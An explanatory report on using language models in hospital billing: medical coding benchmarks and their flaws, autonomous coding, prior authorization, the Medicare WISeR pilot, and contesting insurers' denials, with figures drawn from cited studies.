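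A year later, *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. The researchers compared PLM-ICD, the four-step system from *Code Like Humans*, and an agent that could use nine lookup tools in any order. They scored rare and common codes separately, and ran another test on injuries and their causes, which require several matching codes.

| System | Rare codes | Common codes | Injury and cause codes |
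|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD classifier | 23 | 66 | 26–44 |
| Four fixed steps, Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 61 | 1–3 |
| Free agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 58 | 28–36 |
| Free agent, GPT-5.2 | 33 | 54 | 19–27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with no tools | 18 | 50 | 5–25 |

The numbers are F1 scores, and the last column gives the range of scores across rare, uncommon and common codes. No system was best at everything. PLM-ICD did best on common codes, partly because it had trained on records from the same hospital. The fixed steps worked well for rare diseases but almost never produced the codes for how and where an injury happened. Human coders add those codes to follow the guidelines, but doctors don't always write down anything that would prompt a search for them. The free agent did much better on injuries but still missed most of the codes, usually because none of its searches had returned them.

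#### Codes for office visits

An office visit has only a few possible CPT codes, but the choice depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were. Coders rate the patient's problems, the data the doctor reviewed, and the risk of the treatment. A visit qualifies for a given level if at least two of the three ratings reach it. A doctor who manages one stable chronic illness and prescribes a drug has a low rating for problems and a moderate one for risk, so the rating for data decides the code.

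*Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Oracle, which sells electronic health records, built with GPT-4o to code visits. The model rates each element that determines the code separately, checks its ratings against a list of common mistakes, and does this three times. The system uses the majority rating for each element, and a fixed decision tree turns the ratings into a code. On 99 real visits, the system was 37 percentage points more accurate than a commercial rule-based product and 34 points more accurate than a basic prompt, but only 5 points more accurate than the best single prompt.

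Oracle published only these differences, so the system's actual accuracy could be 60 percent or 95 percent. The expert who labeled the test visits had also helped refine the prompts, which may have fitted the system to that expert's habits. Those habits matter because people disagree so much about these codes. On the 117 visits Oracle used for development, the same expert disagreed with the hospital's professional coders 56 percent of the time.

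#### The newest models

Vals AI, a company that tests models, compares them on 2,755 coding samples from anonymized patient records. Its *MedCode* (2026) page lists Claude Opus 5 first in the results for November 19, 2026, with an accuracy of 63.57 percent. Newer models are not always more accurate, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.80 percent, slightly less than a February preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

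Claude Opus 5 processed each sample in about 25 seconds, for less than 50 cents at its listed prices. A professional coder takes about 30 minutes on an average inpatient record, according to a study that Motzfeldt and colleagues cite. Even if a full hospital record costs several times as much to process as a test sample, having a person check the model's work costs more than running the model.

Specialized software may do better than these general models. In Corti's own comparison, its coding agent beat Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two public sets of records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Corti releases agentic model for medical coding, says it outperforms OpenAI, Anthropic*.

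### Why the scores mislead

Nearly all of these tests compare the software's codes with a single list per record and count every difference as an error. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, measures how closely human coders agree. Two teams coded the same 110 outpatient notes, and 73 percent of the codes that either team used appeared on both lists. Independent coders reviewed every code and rejected 10 percent of one team's codes and 14 percent of the other's. Removing the rejected codes raised agreement only to 77 percent. For one patient, the teams chose entirely different codes, and an auditor judged all of them defensible.

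Shing and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to coding style. Some coders record only the main complaint, while others list every problem in the note. The researchers rated the coding habits behind each dataset on ten scales, such as how specific the codes should be, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 this description along with the note. On the 110 shared notes, the model's F1 score rose from 48 to 70 against one team's codes and from 46 to 66 against the other's. The two human teams would have an F1 of at most about 84 against each other. So more than half of the model's apparent shortfall against human coders came from lacking a description of each team's habits.

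This doesn't carry over to hospital stays. On inpatient records from MIMIC-IV, the model scored 49 without a description of style and 46 with one. Shing and colleagues suspect that their scales, designed for outpatient notes with two or three codes each, don't suit inpatient records with more than fourteen. Until someone tests better scales, nobody can say how much of the inpatient gap is real error.

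The experiment also shows that a hospital can adjust how aggressively software codes. Telling the software to list every documented problem would raise the hospital's coding intensity, meaning how sick its patients look on claims. Some of the habits that Shing and colleagues measured, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor called only probable, come close to breaking the rules.

Errors in the reference codes also distort the scores. The Boston hospital's coders worked from the whole inpatient record, but researchers usually give the model only the discharge summary. Motzfeldt and colleagues report that many of the assigned codes never appear in the clinical notes. A model is marked wrong for missing such a code, even though a person with the same pages could not have found it either.

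Human coders are less accurate than these tests imply. Cook and colleagues cite reviews in which the accuracy of manual coding ranged from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent, with a median near 80 percent in some settings. Nassar and colleagues cite federal inspectors who found that 42 percent of Medicare claims for doctors' visits in 2010 had the wrong code. These studies define accuracy differently, so the 80 percent can't be compared directly with an F1 of 60. A fair comparison would give coders and software the same complete records and have independent auditors judge both.

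#### Rare codes and averages

Other features of the tests also make the software look better than it is. Most studies pool all the codes, so the common ones dominate the result, even though a claim that needs a rare code is incomplete without it. The best version of Qwen3-4B in the study by Wang and colleagues scored 58.7 that way, but only 21.2 when every code counted equally. On just the 50 most common codes, it scored 73.4. Even the 21.2 overstates performance, because the dataset left out codes with fewer than ten training examples.

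#### How errors add up over a claim

Accuracy per code is also a poor measure of how many claims are entirely right. If a claim needs ten codes, the software gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60 percent. The share of fully correct claims falls to 35 percent if accuracy per code is 90 percent, and rises to 90 percent if it is 99 percent. For 95 percent of ten-code claims to be fully correct, the software would need to get about 99.5 percent of codes right. In practice, errors cluster in difficult records, so more claims are fully correct than this calculation predicts.

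Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, had GPT-5 code 1,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV using their discharge summaries, with access to the official index, code list and guidelines. The stays averaged almost 13 codes each. In the best of four setups, the model reproduced the full set of codes for 1 percent of the stays. In 22 of the 25 failures the researchers examined, it had chosen a wrong term or family of codes early on and then made later choices consistent with that error.

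Human coders wouldn't often match each other's lists either, for the reasons Amazon's study gives. GPT-5 was also instructed to leave out a code when in doubt, which lowers recall. But disagreement among coders can't easily explain why the model found at most 37 percent of the codes or got the main diagnosis right in no more than half of the stays.

#### Codes and payment

Some codes affect a hospital's payment far more than others. Suppose the pneumonia patient's stay should have ten codes and the software misses one. If it misses the code for her past smoking, the plan still pays $9,000. If it misses the code for acute respiratory failure, and no other major complication is listed, the plan pays $5,000. Both lists have nine of the ten codes, so they get the same F1 score, and neither is an exact match. A wrong main diagnosis can do even more damage because it can move the stay into a different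 family of DRGs.

To judge whether software is good enough, a hospital would want to know how often it gets the payment right, how large the errors are, and whether they favor the hospital or the insurer. None of the studies above reports this. Nassar and colleagues come closest, because a visit has a single code that sets the price, but they withheld the actual accuracy.

### Coding with no person checking

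A hospital can automate part of its coding by letting software finish the records it codes reliably and sending the rest to people. Radiology was among the first specialties to work this way. A radiology report is short and follows a standard layout, and the order already shows which scan the patient had. Pathology reports are similar. Claims with fewer codes are also more likely to be entirely correct. At 95 percent accuracy per code, a claim with two codes is fully right 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a claim with ten.

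UMass Memorial Health, a hospital system in Massachusetts, adopted automated coding for radiology during a shortage of coders. Research on such narrow tasks is fairly encouraging. Hölter and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuned models did well at assigning German billing codes to radiology reports, though the study still recommended that a person review the results.

#### How a threshold sets the share

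The software scores each record for how likely its codes are to be right. Records above a threshold go straight to billing and a coder reviews the rest, so the share billed without human review depends on the threshold. Suppose a radiology department produces 1,000 reports a day. With a low threshold, 850 might pass, with errors in 3 percent, or about 26 wrong claims a day. With a higher threshold, perhaps only 600 would pass, with errors in 0.5 percent, or three wrong claims. The hospital chooses how many errors to accept when it sets the threshold, so a vendor's claim to automate 85 percent of charts means little without the error rate.

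The share of labor saved is usually smaller than the share of charts that pass, because the software passes the easy ones. Suppose the 600 reports above the threshold would have taken a coder one minute each, and the other 400 take three minutes each. Automating 60 percent of the reports then cuts the department's coding time by only a third, from 1,800 minutes a day to 1,200.

The method works only if the confidence scores are reliable. A classifier such as PLM-ICD produces a probability for each code, which a hospital can compare with the classifier's actual error rate. Language models don't automatically produce a reliable score, so developers look for substitutes. Oracle's system repeats its ratings, and disagreement among them could serve as a warning. The prototype by Hölter and colleagues approves an item only if the model produces a genuine quotation. In a test of four models on 36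 invented cases, this design cut one model's wrongly approved claims from 14 to 5, compared with letting the model decide everything, but it made two of the models less accurate overall.

Asking the model to check its own work is less promising. In the tests by Yock and colleagues, agents had already looked up and verified 74 to 95 percent of the wrong codes they submitted. Agents tended to find correct codes earlier in a session, so timing was a better signal of whether a code was right.

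Long inpatient records are the hardest to code without human review, because they need many codes and a single error can be expensive. A tool that assists the coder may save more time on these records than a system that works alone. Hölter and colleagues cite a Scandinavian randomized trial in which coders worked both with and without an AI tool. The tool cut the median time to code longer texts by 46 percent but did not significantly improve accuracy. If the same saving applied to a 30-minute inpatient record, the coder would finish in about 16 minutes. The trial shows that software can cut coding time substantially while a person still approves every code, though it doesn't establish that American hospitals would save as much.

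#### Who answers for a wrong code

The hospital remains responsible for its claims, whether a person or software chose the codes. Under the federal False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to a government program can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate fraud. An honest mistake doesn't break this law, but the hospital must still return any overpayment it identifies. The act also covers anyone who knowingly causes someone else to submit a false claim, so a software vendor could be liable. With private insurers, the consequences depend mainly on the contract, which often lets the insurer audit past claims and take money back.

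Oracle avoids part of this problem by describing its system as an assistive tool and leaving final responsibility with physicians and coders. Autonomous coding leaves no such person responsible. A software fault can also put the same wrong code on thousands of claims before anyone notices, whereas a tired coder may get one chart wrong. If the hospital had warning signs and kept sending the claims, it would be harder to defend the error as an honest one.

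Insurers' denials won't reveal all of the software's coding mistakes. An insurer has good reason to challenge a code that raises the payment, but little reason to point out one that the hospital forgot. To find both kinds of mistake, a hospital has to pay coders to recheck a random sample of the charts that the software has already finished.

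## Insurance checks, prior authorization and form filling

Before a planned treatment, hospital staff check the patient's coverage, find out whether the insurer has to approve the treatment, and if so prepare a request. Hospitals already do most coverage checks through ordinary electronic messages. Language models can do much of the reading and drafting for a request, but they can't supply evidence missing from the record or take a doctor's place in a dispute. Insurers decide how many requests hospitals have to make, and in six states a Medicare program that uses AI now requires them for treatments that didn't need them before.

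### Checking coverage

Hospitals send eligibility checks to insurers in an electronic format that federal rules require. In a letter to federal health officials, the American Hospital Association (2026) describes this exchange as deeply embedded in hospitals' billing systems, which run the checks both individually and in large batches.

Language models have little left to automate in insurance eligibility checks, because 96 percent are already fully electronic. Staff still log in to a portal or phone the insurer when the reply lacks a detail they need, such as how many physical therapy visits the patient has left, and an AI agent could take over some of that work. CAQH lists eligibility checks among the main uses of AI at the one-quarter of providers that use AI.

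### From the doctor's order to the insurer's answer

Suppose the pneumonia patient recovers and later needs a knee replacement. Staff first check whether her plan requires approval. KFF, a health policy research organization, analyzed federal data in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and reports that 99 percent of Medicare Advantage members need approval for some services, most often expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. The list of services that need approval differs by plan. A language model can look up the procedure if someone keeps its copy of each list current.

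Suppose her plan covers the operation only if an X-ray shows severe arthritis and three months of other treatment have failed. Staff search her chart for the X-ray report, the physical therapy notes and a record of any injections. This step suits a language model best because the evidence is scattered through long notes and the model can pick out the passages that meet each condition. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) explains how such tools can pull information from the record, draft the explanation of why the patient needs the treatment, link the supporting documents and check that the request is complete. The brief summarizes their article in the journal Health Affairs, *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*. Utilization review is how insurers judge whether a patient needs the care.

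The model can't find evidence that isn't in the chart. If the patient had physical therapy at a clinic with a separate record system, someone has to get the notes from that clinic. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet and the patient has to come back. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter. After Medicare began requiring approval, he made an extra trip, and his clinic then asked him to come back again to fill out a form about how he felt.

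A model can also invent evidence. It might write that the patient completed physical therapy because such letters usually include that statement, and a person has to catch the error before the request goes out. Mello and colleagues assessed AI tools at Stanford's own hospitals and found that some of the staff who prepare these requests had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and where it fails.

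Some insurers don't make their criteria clear, so neither a person nor a model can identify what to look for. Software can infer the criteria from an insurer's past decisions, but it then treats past denials as correct, even if many were wrong.

Next, someone enters the request in the insurer's web portal or sends it by fax. A browser agent, a language model that clicks and types on web pages, can enter requests on many portals. It is less likely than a fixed script to fail when a button moves, but it can't bypass the insurer's access rules. In Washington state, one Medicare contractor lets only the employee who submitted a request see its progress, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Colleagues can't follow up when that employee is away.

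If the insurer doesn't respond, staff call. Voice agents, which combine speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice, can make the call, work through the menu, wait on hold and ask for the status of a request. This saves the most time when the question is simple and the wait is long. If the insurer's representative raises a clinical problem or won't talk to a machine, a staff member takes over.

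Just before or after refusing a request, an insurer may offer a "peer-to-peer" call, in which one of its doctors discusses the case with the patient's doctor. Software can prepare a summary for the call, but the insurer expects to speak to a clinician responsible for the patient's care.

Mello and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how widely hospitals and insurers use AI in this work or how well it performs. Each of these steps looks at least partly automatable, but it is unclear how many requests could go from the doctor's order to an approval without hospital staff.

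### How many requests, and how long they take

The best counts of prior authorization requests come from Medicare Advantage plans, which must report their decisions to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. KFF found that the plans decided 52.8 million requests in 2024, up from 49.8 million in 2023. Membership also grew, and requests per member have stayed close to 1.7 since 2019, apart from a dip during the pandemic.

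The plans approved more than 90 percent of the requests in full and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7 percent, wholly or in part. Patients and providers appealed only 11.5 percent of the denials, but 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. KFF notes that a successful appeal may mean that the insurer was wrong or that the original request lacked a document. Software that checks requests for completeness could prevent denials caused by missing documents, but not those caused by an insurer's mistake.

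Insurers differ greatly in how much prior authorization work they create. UnitedHealth's plans received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8 percent of them, while Elevance's received 3.0 per member and denied 4.2 percent. Both therefore issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

Estimates of the staff time spent on prior authorization usually come from a survey by the American Medical Association, which represents doctors and campaigns against prior authorization. According to the American Hospital Association's account of the survey, doctors and their staff complete about 40 requests per physician each week, which takes nearly two business days. That is a little under 24 minutes per request, close to CAQH's separate estimate of 24 minutes for a request done by hand. Both figures are based on respondents' reports of their own time.

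By CAQH's figures, a prior authorization request takes 10 minutes electronically and 24 minutes manually. At those rates, the requests made in 2024 to Medicare Advantage plans, which cover about 33 million people, would have taken hospitals and doctors' offices between 8.8 million and 21 million hours, or the work of roughly 4,400 to 10,600 full-time employees. Most of that time would have gone into requests that the insurer approved.

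### How insurers use AI on the same requests

An insurer has to read what the hospital sends, compare it with the coverage rules and decide. State insurance commissioners surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states, and 84 percent said they use AI or machine learning, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). That figure covers every kind of task, including programs for managing chronic diseases. Mello and colleagues report that, in the same survey, 37 percent used AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims.

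The least controversial use is sorting requests. Software extracts the facts from each request, checks them against the rules, approves the clear cases immediately and leaves the rest to nurses and doctors. When CMS asked Medicare Advantage companies about such systems, they reported significantly faster decisions, particularly approvals (CMS, *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services*, 2025). An instant approval also saves the hospital follow-up calls, but its staff or software still has to prepare the request.

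AI can influence the harder cases even when a person makes the decision. A reviewer who sees only a model's summary and its recommendation to deny may miss the passage that supports approval. Mello and colleagues propose that insurers use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that clinicians assess complex requests without an AI-written summary. They accept that this would save less time. They also doubt that insurers can supervise the AI tools they already have, since one large company has adopted about 1,000. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI.

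#### Laws that require a person to deny

In Medicare Advantage, a physician or another qualified professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and a plan can't rely on an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances. Medicaid rules require that "an individual" with suitable expertise make any decision to refuse a service. A growing number of states have added their own laws. Illinois, for example, allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as medically unnecessary, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated system at any time.

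These laws have large gaps. KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in plans their employers fund themselves, which federal law exempts from most state insurance rules. The state laws also don't necessarily apply to administrative denials, such as when a plan excludes the service. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers cumbersome, but it isn't clear whether that would include these laws.

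The laws preserve little work for people because they generally allow software to approve requests on its own. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials of 2024, about 340 full-time reviewers could handle them all. The laws apply to insurers, so hospitals can still use software to prepare and send their requests.

### What a common data standard removes

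Some of the work exists only because hospitals' and insurers' computers can't exchange the necessary information. A standard electronic format for prior authorization requests has existed for years, but adoption has been slow. The fully electronic share rose from 31 percent in CAQH's 2023 index to 40 percent in 2025. One obstacle is that the industry has no efficient standard way to send the accompanying clinical documents, so these often go by fax or mail. CAQH (2026) estimates that a provider saves 15 minutes by sending a request in the standard format instead of by fax, email or mail, and that full adoption would save $461 million, only about 0.6 percent of what the industry spends on all its medical exchanges.

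CMS-0057-F, a federal rule that CMS published in February 2024, covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and some plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Since January 1, 2026, most of these insurers have had to answer standard prior authorization requests within seven calendar days and urgent ones within 72 hours, and to publish statistics on their decisions. By January 1, 2027, they must also offer an application programming interface (API) that uses a newer health data format called FHIR and lets a hospital's software query the insurer's directly.

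With the API, a hospital's record system can check whether the knee replacement needs approval. The insurer's system returns a list of the information required, which the record system can partly fill in from the chart. The hospital then sends the request and receives the decision through the same connection. None of these steps requires a language model, and nobody has to search a plan's website or retype the patient's details.

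A language model is useful when the insurer asks for information that the record doesn't hold in a separate data field. Software can copy a date of birth or a test result by fixed rules, but the fact that three months of other treatment have failed may appear only in a doctor's notes. The American Hospital Association wants insurers to rely on structured questionnaires and fears that some will keep asking for whole documents, which would leave more reading for staff or a language model.

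The savings from the standard and from the model overlap, because a browser agent that fills in a portal and an API that replaces the portal eliminate the same typing. If a hospital adopts both and compares the result with its old fax-based process, it may credit AI with time that the standard saved.

#### What the rule leaves out

The 2024 rule doesn't cover drugs, not even those that hospitals administer, such as chemotherapy. In 2026, CMS proposed a rule (CMS-0062-P) that would add drugs and move prior authorization to FHIR across the industry, not just at the insurers covered by the 2024 rule. The American Hospital Association supports the change but asked CMS not to require the new format until January 2029.

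The rule also doesn't change insurers' medical criteria, so an insurer that fully complies can still make excessive demands, and make them faster. The hospital association complains that the 2026 proposal doesn't explain clearly enough what providers should do when the electronic connection fails. Staff would presumably go back to using phones and portals.

Many hospitals and doctors' offices aren't ready either. CAQH's *FHIR + Interoperability* (2025) reports that in summer 2025, 63 percent of medical plans were developing the API, compared with about 20 percent of providers. The provider figure is too high, because it leaves out more than 100 respondents who had not begun or didn't know. Plans expected to handle 72 percent of their requests through the API in 2028, but providers expected only 41 percent, which would leave most requests in older channels.

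### Medicare's WISeR experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has mostly paid for care without requiring prior approval. It reviewed about 628,000 requests in fiscal 2024, or 2 for every 100 beneficiaries. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need approval for 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including spinal steroid injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

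Technology companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must review every denial. The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Critics say this rewards denials. To counter this, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and CMS can reduce the company's pay if its decisions are inaccurate or late.

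The program created new work for hospitals. They can choose not to file a request, but the claim then goes through medical review before Medicare pays, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. If the contractor refuses a request, the hospital can resubmit it or ask for a doctor-to-doctor call. The American Hospital Association objects that patients have no right to a formal appeal until after the treatment.

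The most detailed account of delays comes from the Washington State Hospital Association's April 2026 survey of 16 hospitals, which Cantwell published. Procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange now took four to eight weeks. The University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days on average for answers, although CMS requires them within three days, or one day in urgent cases. Hospitals said they had added staff and hours to handle the requests, but the report does not include a count of the added staff. Cantwell and the association both oppose the program.

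CMS told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that it had no evidence of inappropriate denials and would take corrective action against contractors that fell short. It also said requests can take longer when they go through the contractors that process ordinary Medicare claims. The three-day limit applies only to requests sent through the technology companies' own portals. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called waits of several weeks unacceptable but defended the program's aim, citing fast-rising spending on skin substitutes.

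CMS letters that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit confirm many of the delays. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Ohio's portal missed even an extended deadline. In March, CMS warned the Washington contractor about "denial patterns that raise questions." A month later, it said it had no evidence of inappropriate denials. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the foundation's account of about 1,000 pages of records, goes further, describing widespread delays and denials as well as reports of harm to patients. The letters that Hanson reviewed don't show what happened to individual patients.

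Much of the early trouble came from ordinary software and coordination problems. In Arizona, doctors got approval but then had their claims refused because Medicare needed a tracking number that often arrived days later, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. In Texas, by contrast, the contractor said it approved 62 percent of requests on first submission and 84 percent after a physician's review, with most approvals coming the same day.

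Better portals could shorten the delays, but hospitals would still have to file requests that Medicare didn't previously require. If reviews cost little, an insurer can more easily require prior authorization for more services, which fits the Peterson institute's concern about rising volumes. An insurer can also remove the work by dropping the requirement. Major insurers say they have cut 11 percent of their prior authorizations since making a voluntary pledge in 2025, and CMS planned to start exempting doctors in WISeR in July if at least 90 percent of their requests were approved.

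Congress may end the WISeR pilot. A House committee approved a ban on funding it in June, although the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The stopgap spending law that has kept the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

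## Contesting insurers' denials

An insurer can reject or reduce a claim after treatment even if it approved the treatment beforehand. The hospital then has to work out why and decide whether to contest the decision. Language models can draft an appeal letter in seconds, which makes it more worthwhile to contest small denials. But many denials only require the hospital to correct the claim, and there is little evidence that AI-written appeals win more often than those staff write.

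### What goes wrong, and how hospitals fix it

The simplest denials come from missing or wrong data, such as a mistyped member number. Correcting these errors takes almost no judgment, and ordinary software can do much of it.

Disputes over late filing are also mostly about facts. The contract gives the hospital a fixed period to submit a claim, and if the insurer says the claim arrived too late, staff look for the electronic receipt. Without a receipt, arguing is unlikely to help.

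When the insurer finds no authorization on file, staff check whether the hospital obtained one and, if so, send the authorization number. If nobody requested authorization, staff can request it retroactively. Some plans allow this in emergencies, and someone has to judge whether the case qualifies.

Coding disputes need more expertise. A coder decides whether the hospital should correct the original code or defend it. The dispute over the pneumonia patient's respiratory failure needs a nurse or doctor, because the plan doubts that she had the condition.

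Medical necessity denials usually take the most judgment to contest. The insurer says the patient didn't need the treatment, or could have had it somewhere cheaper. The hospital has to show that the patient met the plan's clinical criteria, or that the criteria don't fit the case. A doctor may have to make that argument by phone.

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) lists the reasons insurers gave for denying in-network claims under private plans bought through the Affordable Care Act's federal website. The largest category was "other," at 36 percent of reasons. Administrative problems, including duplicate claims, missing information and late filing, made up 25 percent, excluded services 13 percent, lack of prior authorization or a referral 9 percent, and medical necessity only 5 percent.

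Insurers' practices differ so much that the averages are a poor guide to any one plan. At Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, for example, lack of authorization or a referral accounted for 97 percent of the reasons for denial. The percentages are also shares of reasons, not dollars. Medical necessity disputes probably involve more than 5 percent of the money at stake for hospitals, because one dispute can put payment for a whole inpatient stay at risk.

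### Denial and reversal rates

The table combines KFF's data on marketplace claims and Medicare Advantage requests with two other sources. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers standard (non-urgent) requests to the largest insurers in 2025. *Variation in medical claim denials* (Weinreb and Landon, 2026) uses a commercial database to follow 234 million claims from 2019.

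| Decisions | Year | Denied | Reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims, in network | 2024 | 19% | 34% of appeals | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization | 2024 | 7.7% | 80.7% of appeals | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, largest insurers | 2025 | 12% | 67% of appeals | KFF |
| Medicaid managed care prior authorization, largest insurers | 2025 | 14% | 47% of appeals | KFF |
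| Marketplace prior authorization, largest insurers | 2025 | 18% | 43% of appeals | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage inpatient claims | 2019 | 20.0% | 58.5% of denials | Weinreb and Landon |
| Commercial inpatient claims | 2019 | 14.9% | 72.8% of denials | Weinreb and Landon |
| Medicaid inpatient claims | 2019 | 14.4% | 65.1% of denials | Weinreb and Landon |

These rates can't be compared directly. The marketplace figure of 19 percent excludes claims that the insurer first denied and later paid. Weinreb and Landon's 20 percent for Medicare Advantage covers first decisions, weighted by claim value. After hospitals contested those decisions, only 8.3 percent remained denied.

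The sources also define an appeal differently. KFF's marketplace data count formal appeals, which followed fewer than 1 percent of denials. Weinreb and Landon count any resubmission of a denied claim, even one that only fixes a typing error. In their terms,

overturn rate = appeal rate × win rate.

Medicare Advantage insurers eventually paid 58.5 percent of the inpatient money they had denied, so hospitals must have resubmitted claims for at least that share of it.

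Even the two Medicare Advantage denial rates for prior authorization are hard to compare. KFF weighted the 2025 results by each insurer's membership because insurers didn't have to publish the number of requests. UnitedHealth receives few requests per member and denies an unusually large share of them, so weighting by membership raises the average. The change in weighting probably explains at least part of the apparent increase from 7.7 to 12 percent.

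Hospital surveys have found similar rates of initial denial. In a voluntary survey of Premier's members, cited by Weinreb and Landon, hospitals and other providers said that private insurers initially denied 14 to 17 percent of claims, compared with 8 percent for traditional Medicare. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *17% of Medicare Advantage claims are denied; 57% are overturned*, a larger study of 2019 Medicare Advantage claims found that plans initially denied 17 percent and later reversed 57 percent of those denials. Providers still lost 7.2 percent of the amount they billed.

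### Why so few denials lead to an appeal

Marketplace insurers issued final denials for about 85 million in-network claims in 2024 and received about 263,000 appeals. Many of the denials that weren't appealed were presumably correct, such as refusals to pay twice for the same service, and hospitals may have pursued others through their own contracts with the insurer. Appealing can also be expensive. Weinreb and Landon cite a study in which it cost about half the denied revenue, so a provider would need about an even chance of winning to break even.

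In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey, *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, only about half of privately insured adults whose household had a denial said they challenged it. The others often thought a challenge would make no difference, doubted they had the right to make one, or didn't know whom to contact. The survey's rate is far above 1 percent, probably because people remember being refused care their doctor recommended and never hear about most rejected claims.

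Patients can sometimes take a dispute to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. The Commonwealth Fund notes that federal rules limit this review to denials based on medical necessity.

Hospitals with little money may also be less able to contest denials. Weinreb and Landon found that insurers initially denied 18.3 percent of inpatient claims from safety-net hospitals, which treat many low-income patients, and 14.7 percent from other hospitals. The safety-net hospitals also recovered a smaller share of the denied amount, 64.0 percent against 70.7 percent. Understaffed billing offices could explain this, in which case cheap appeal software would help these hospitals most. But the researchers couldn't see the reasons for the denials, so weaker contracts or differences in billing could also be responsible.

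### An AI-assisted appeal, step by step

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to contest the plan's rejection of the pneumonia patient's respiratory failure diagnosis. The model first reads the denial notice, which combines standard reason codes with a short explanation. It extracts the reason, the deadline and where to send the appeal. If it mistakes the clinical dispute for a coding error, the rest of its work will address the wrong issue.

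Software can also look for similar past denials. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) gives instructions for an agent that searches past claims for the same combination of denial codes and lists the documents and arguments that overturned those denials. If the agent finds no match, it refers the analyst to the claims department.

Next, the model retrieves the plan's policy on respiratory failure and the relevant terms of the hospital's contract. It needs the versions that applied on the date of the stay. If the hospital never loaded the contract into the system, the model may apply general rules that don't bind this insurer.

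The model then searches the chart for oxygen readings, breathing rate and treatment, and records where each appears. If nobody measured her oxygen level before giving her oxygen, the appeal may fail. The model should also report evidence against the hospital's case, such as a note that she was breathing comfortably, since the plan's reviewer may find it too.

Once the evidence is collected, the model drafts a letter that matches each requirement in the policy to a fact in the chart. Invented references were a serious problem in early models. In 2023, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* reported that ChatGPT made up 47 percent of the references it gave.

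Newer models seem much better, though the tests used different tasks. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, from March 2026, examined 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote for kidney treatments. Twenty-seven letters had valid citations, and only one letter contained a false statement. It requested a phosphate-lowering drug but cited a trial of an anemia drug. The diagnosis codes were correct in 23 letters, so about one letter in five had a coding mistake that alone could cause a denial.

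A person then checks the draft. Software can confirm that a cited trial exists, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the trial supports the argument. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which presents a collection of legal and medical texts about coverage, warns that careless use of poor letter generators harms the most vulnerable patients. Accuracy matters most when the patient's condition is dire or the reviewer might overlook something important.

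Finally, staff or a browser agent files the letter with the supporting records and checks its status until the plan responds. If the plan upholds the denial, the next level of appeal has its own deadline, which the software must also track.

### How one system looks up the insurer's rules

*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model takes a question about a claim and selects which tools to use. One tool estimates the chance of denial with a conventional statistical model trained on past claims. Others identify what raises the risk, find risky combinations of codes, and recalculate the risk after a change such as adding an authorization.

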